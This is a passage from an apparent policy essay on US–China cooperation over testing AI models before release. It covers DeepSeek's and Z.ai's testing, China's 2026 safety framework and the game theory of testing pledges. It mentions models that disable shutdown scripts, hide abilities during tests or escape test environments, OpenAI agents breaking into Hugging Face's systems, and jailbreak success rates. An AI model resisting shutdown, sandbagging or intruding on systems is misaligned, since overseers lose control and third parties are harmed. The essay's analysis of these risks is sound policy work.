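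DeepSeek nevertheless paid to test for dangers that Chinese regulators had treated as secondary. No Chinese rule is known to require these tests, and an embarrassing result became public. Compliance alone does not easily explain this, and foreign sales may be part of the reason. Graylin and colleagues report that foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese developers, and foreign businesses have more reason to ask about hacking than about Chinese political censorship.

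### A staged release and a new framework

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 after delaying them for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. This is the clearest known case of a Chinese developer delaying part of a release because of a dangerous ability. The newsletter AI Safety in China called it a "staged model release". In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can withhold the weights if the early steps reveal a problem.

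The delay fits the first of the 2024 promises, to take appropriate precautions with open-source projects, though nobody has shown that Z.ai acted because of that promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had already rated the company more transparent than its Chinese peers in July.

The precautions were limited, as Anthropic showed when its simple attacks on the model later succeeded. Two weeks was enough time to test the model and make some repairs, but Z.ai still published weights that anyone can alter.

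Official Chinese guidance also covers dangers like this. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, has published a new version of its AI safety framework each year since 2024. It released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disable shutdown scripts, hide their abilities when they recognise a test, or break out of a test environment and enter real systems. It warns that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex cyberattacks, and that users can strip the safeguards from open models. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control.

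The framework covers much more than what chatbots say, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test for these dangers. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told a Chinese news programme that the framework isn't binding law, although regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). TC260 also still calls AI development the first priority.

### Slow convergence or compliance on paper

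One reading of this record is that Chinese companies signed promises that placed no burden on them. The promises included no duty to hold back a dangerous model, and two years later the companies still rarely publish test results. They check content because the law requires it. On this view, the 2025 disclosures were public relations, and the September framework will remain a statement of intent until a regulator enforces it.

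The other reading is that Chinese developers and officials are slowly coming to test for the same dangers as their American and British counterparts, because those dangers now affect China too. In 2023 an untested chatbot could embarrass the government but was unlikely to break into a power company. By the summer of 2026 the best Chinese models could carry out attacks on small company networks, and criminals can use an open-weight model against targets in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago. China has more reason to test its own models as the harm it can expect from them grows, whatever the United States does. The timing supports this reading, since Z.ai's delay and DeepSeek's assessment came within four months of each other, once those abilities had appeared.

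Other factors may also explain the timing. China and the United States were preparing for talks on AI in September, which gave officials and companies a reason to appear responsible. According to Graylin and colleagues, reports also emerged in July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. A developer that hoped to keep publishing its weights therefore had good reason to show it could do so carefully.

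The first reading seems right about most of the companies, and the second about the direction of change. The signs of convergence come mainly from two developers and from officials whose guidance isn't binding. Neither developer is known to have cancelled a release because of a test, and the longest publicly known delay is two weeks. An American official deciding how long to test would be wrong to assume either that Chinese competitors are pausing for a similar length of time or that they don't test at all.

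## What a pledge to test adds if testing already pays

If a country gains from testing its own models whatever its rival does, it will test them with or without a promise. A promise to test then changes nothing, and keeping it is no evidence of good faith, because even a government that planned to break every agreement that went against its interests would run the tests. The promise seems pointless for the same reason it is easy to keep, and anyone who recommends it as a first promise between the United States and China has to address that.

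### Harmony and cooperation

In *After Hegemony*, a political science study of how states work together in the world economy, Keohane (1984) uses "harmony" for situations in which each state's self-interested policies automatically help the others reach their goals. States in harmony don't need to promise each other anything. They need to cooperate, which means adjusting their conduct to one another's preferences, only if their policies conflict or might conflict. If they make no attempt to adjust, and each sees the others' policies as an obstacle, the result is discord.

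By this definition, a country's pledge to run tests that already benefit it isn't cooperation. It isn't necessarily harmony either, because testing can be a dominant choice for one country without benefiting the others, as harmony requires. When OpenAI repairs a safeguard after a British test, the United States benefits, and a hospital in Shanghai is also slightly safer from criminals who use OpenAI's models. When the US National Security Agency gets early access to test a model that is good at hacking, the United States benefits again, but Chinese officials may worry about what else the agency will do with the model.

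### Why a perfect record may mean little

States keep most of their treaties, and by the early 1990s some scholars had concluded that international agreements need little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She goes to concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and in one that hasn't cut them. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

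Governments also choose what they sign. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's "depth of cooperation", or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to retaliate for two periods can protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

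A pledge to run only the tests that each country would run anyway has no depth. Downs and colleagues object to using compliance with shallow treaties as evidence that demanding ones would hold without enforcement, though not to shallow treaties themselves. If China kept a promise to run two weeks of tests, an American negotiator would have little more reason to expect it to keep a promise to slow AI development.

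The scholars they criticise think states usually break agreements because the wording is vague or because they lack the means to comply, and seldom because they set out to cheat. That point applies to testing too. A Chinese developer that is short of chips and has never run a biological test might fail to keep its government's promise for both reasons. Clearer wording and technical help would then achieve more than a threat.

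### Holding a government to its own interest

A policy can be good for a country and still fail in domestic politics. In Keohane's example, countries gain overall from free trade, but governments still protect influential industries that foreign competition would hurt. Testing has a similar problem, because developers bear most of the cost of a delay and voters don't notice the accidents that tests prevent.

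A published pledge makes it more embarrassing for a government to drop its tests when a large company complains or an election approaches. It does this even if a rival country cheats, so the effect doesn't depend on verification.

A pledge to test may add little. American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that neither the dialogue nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of US administration. A law would bind an American government more firmly than a pledge, which one president can make without waiting for Congress and the next can drop just as easily.

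A badly worded pledge could even do harm. If the United States promised to test only as long as China did, a policy that made sense on its own would look like a concession, and American developers could cite the first report of Chinese cheating as a reason to stop. A safer pledge would commit each country to a minimum level of testing regardless of what the other did, and make only the testing beyond that minimum conditional.

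### Better tests and earlier warnings

Sharing test methods can reduce the harm from a rival's models, which a country's own tests can't do. *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by Knight and Singer (2026), cites US government research in which a DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to common jailbreaks 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. If Chinese developers learned to find and repair such weaknesses, Americans would be safer too, though the benefit would be smaller for open-weight models.

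Knight and Singer want the two countries to compare how they organise red teams and use AI models in place of human attackers. The countries would also discuss how to run laboratory studies that use harmless experiments to test whether a model helps people do dangerous work. If Chinese developers took the advice and then skipped the tests, the United States would have lost some time and given away whatever the advice revealed.

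A channel for reporting incidents can benefit the country that sends the warning as well as the one that receives it. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of an American company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. If they had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Washington would have wanted to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposed a standing channel for such cases in May 2026. Beijing might not believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Records of what the agents did would be more convincing, but they would also reveal something about the model.

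The two countries could also recognise each other's tests, so that a company selling in both wouldn't have to repeat them. This seems a long way off, because Chinese regulators test mainly for forbidden content and neither government is likely to trust the other's findings about weapons.

### The locks on American nuclear weapons

The United States has helped a rival with safety before, after adopting a measure for its own reasons. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records the decision and notes that the Atomic Energy Commission would need extra money for it.

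According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, American officials wanted to stop an ally from seizing a weapon and to prevent "a psychotic attempt to fire one". The locks reduced both dangers whether or not Soviet weapons had them. Knight and Singer write that during the Cold War, American scientists also shared information with the Soviet Union about technology to prevent unauthorised use. This served the United States because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans.

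The parallel supports sharing methods more than it supports a pledge, since Kennedy's decision didn't depend on a Soviet promise. Sharing may also be riskier with AI, because methods for bringing out a model's hidden abilities might help a developer improve its own models, while knowing how to lock a bomb doesn't help anyone build a more powerful one.

### What sharing a test can give away

A set of questions about making a virus can reveal which steps are difficult, and a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. Knight and Singer would therefore keep exact attack methods secret, along with the biological and chemical details that mark a model as dangerous. They would also rule out any exchange that required access to a model's inner workings.

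That line is easy to draw for laboratory security or the number of volunteers a study needs, but harder for red-teaming, because an automated attacker good enough to test safeguards is also good enough to break them. Even a choice of topic can reveal what a model can do. If American testers suddenly wanted to discuss a new kind of attack, their Chinese counterparts might guess that an American model could carry it out. Brundage and Werner accept that abilities and safety are closely linked in AI, but point out that the same was true of nuclear technology, and rivals still cooperated on it.

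Much of the general method is already public. Chinese researchers can read NIST's draft guidance on laboratory studies with novices, so discussing it with them would probably reveal little more. Developers have also found ways to share a safeguard without revealing the secrets behind it. According to the Asia Society, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic also built filters for dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method through an industry body.

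The Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants such abilities to spread to third parties. Hacking is more sensitive, since Americans accuse China of targeting their critical infrastructure. But the classified benchmark in Washington's June 2026 order covers only hacking, the subject Washington would be least willing to discuss.

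### More testing than either country would do alone

A pledge can add the most when it gets both countries to test for longer than either would choose alone. In the earlier example with weekly figures, successive weeks of testing removed 15, 8, 4 and 3 units of harm at home. A country lost 2.5 from each week's delay if its rival was also testing and 5 if it wasn't. Suppose a fifth week would remove 2 more units of harm, and every unit a country prevents at home also saves its rival one unit. One country's gain from each week, leaving out the small direct cost of the tests, is then as follows.

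| Week of testing | Both countries test | Only this country tests | Only the rival tests | Neither tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

In week 2, the country should test whether or not its rival does, so a pledge adds nothing. In weeks 3 and 4, it should test only if the rival does. A pledge that both governments believed would get them both to test, and neither would then gain by cheating.

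Week 5 is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries are better off if both test that week than if neither does, but each does best if only its rival tests. A country that secretly skipped week 5 would gain 0.5. If its rival caught it and dropped week 5 for the next release, the country that cheated would lose 1.5. The pledge can therefore hold if the chance of getting caught is greater than one in three.

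A pledge to run longer tests would be harder to enforce. If a sixth week removed only 1.5 units of harm, a country would gain 1 by skipping it and lose only 0.5 on each release without the deal. To deter skipping, the rival would have to retaliate for at least three releases, even if it caught every cheat. Downs and colleagues found the same pattern with tariffs.

Catching a country that skips its tests is hard because testing leaves few traces outsiders can see. Tracking computing power, as Brundage and Werner suggest, might reveal a large training run, but it would probably not show whether a developer had spent a month on tests. A promise about results would be easier to check. For example, a country could promise that no newly released model will help with a listed set of attacks when someone uses a publicly known jailbreak. A rival could then test the model itself after release, as CAISI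 already does with Chinese models. A developer might keep such a promise without much testing, but its model would still have passed the rival's check.

Military systems are a harder case because governments keep them secret. CSIS wants both governments to test any AI system before using it to advise on nuclear, military or crisis decisions, without sharing model weights or classified data. In one study it cites, the Chinese model Qwen2 chose to escalate a crisis almost 45 per cent of the time, and two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as aggressive. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Each government has its own reasons to avoid bad advice in a crisis, but it also has a great deal to lose if the other follows such advice, and no obvious way to check that the other has run the tests.

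### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. Washington had not published a matching statement by the time the Asia Society wrote its analysis.

The American and Chinese governments each published a text after Xi's visit to Washington in September. The passages on AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American text also uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese uses "AI", because President Trump dislikes the usual name.

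Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit. Neither passage mentions testing models before release, defines an incident, or mentions a duty for either government to report one.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one side's spoken account, and the agreement it describes doesn't concern testing models before release.

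The written promises of September require very little. Both governments could keep them by holding a meeting and opening a line of communication, which would be almost no evidence that either would keep a demanding promise to test. The promises may still be worth having. Keohane argues that international arrangements are easier to maintain than to create, so a channel set up for incidents could later be used to discuss test methods.

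That would require the right people to use it. The Asia Society finds that in both countries, the people who know how to test models are not the people with authority. CAISI is the clearest American example, and China has no clearly empowered evaluator. The Asia Society expects even modest arrangements to take at least one to two years.

Knight and Singer say the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks and China sent diplomats, but the Asia Society says both sides relied on generalists. Knight and Singer suggest bringing in researchers close to the Chinese government, such as those at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and using UK AISI as a go-between.

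Disputes over other issues also threaten the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect new American restrictions on AI chips to strain relations. A modest first exchange might still be possible. Testers from both countries could examine an open-weight model that they can all download, such as GLM-5.3, and compare how they measured its safeguards. Neither side would have to give the other access to an unreleased model.
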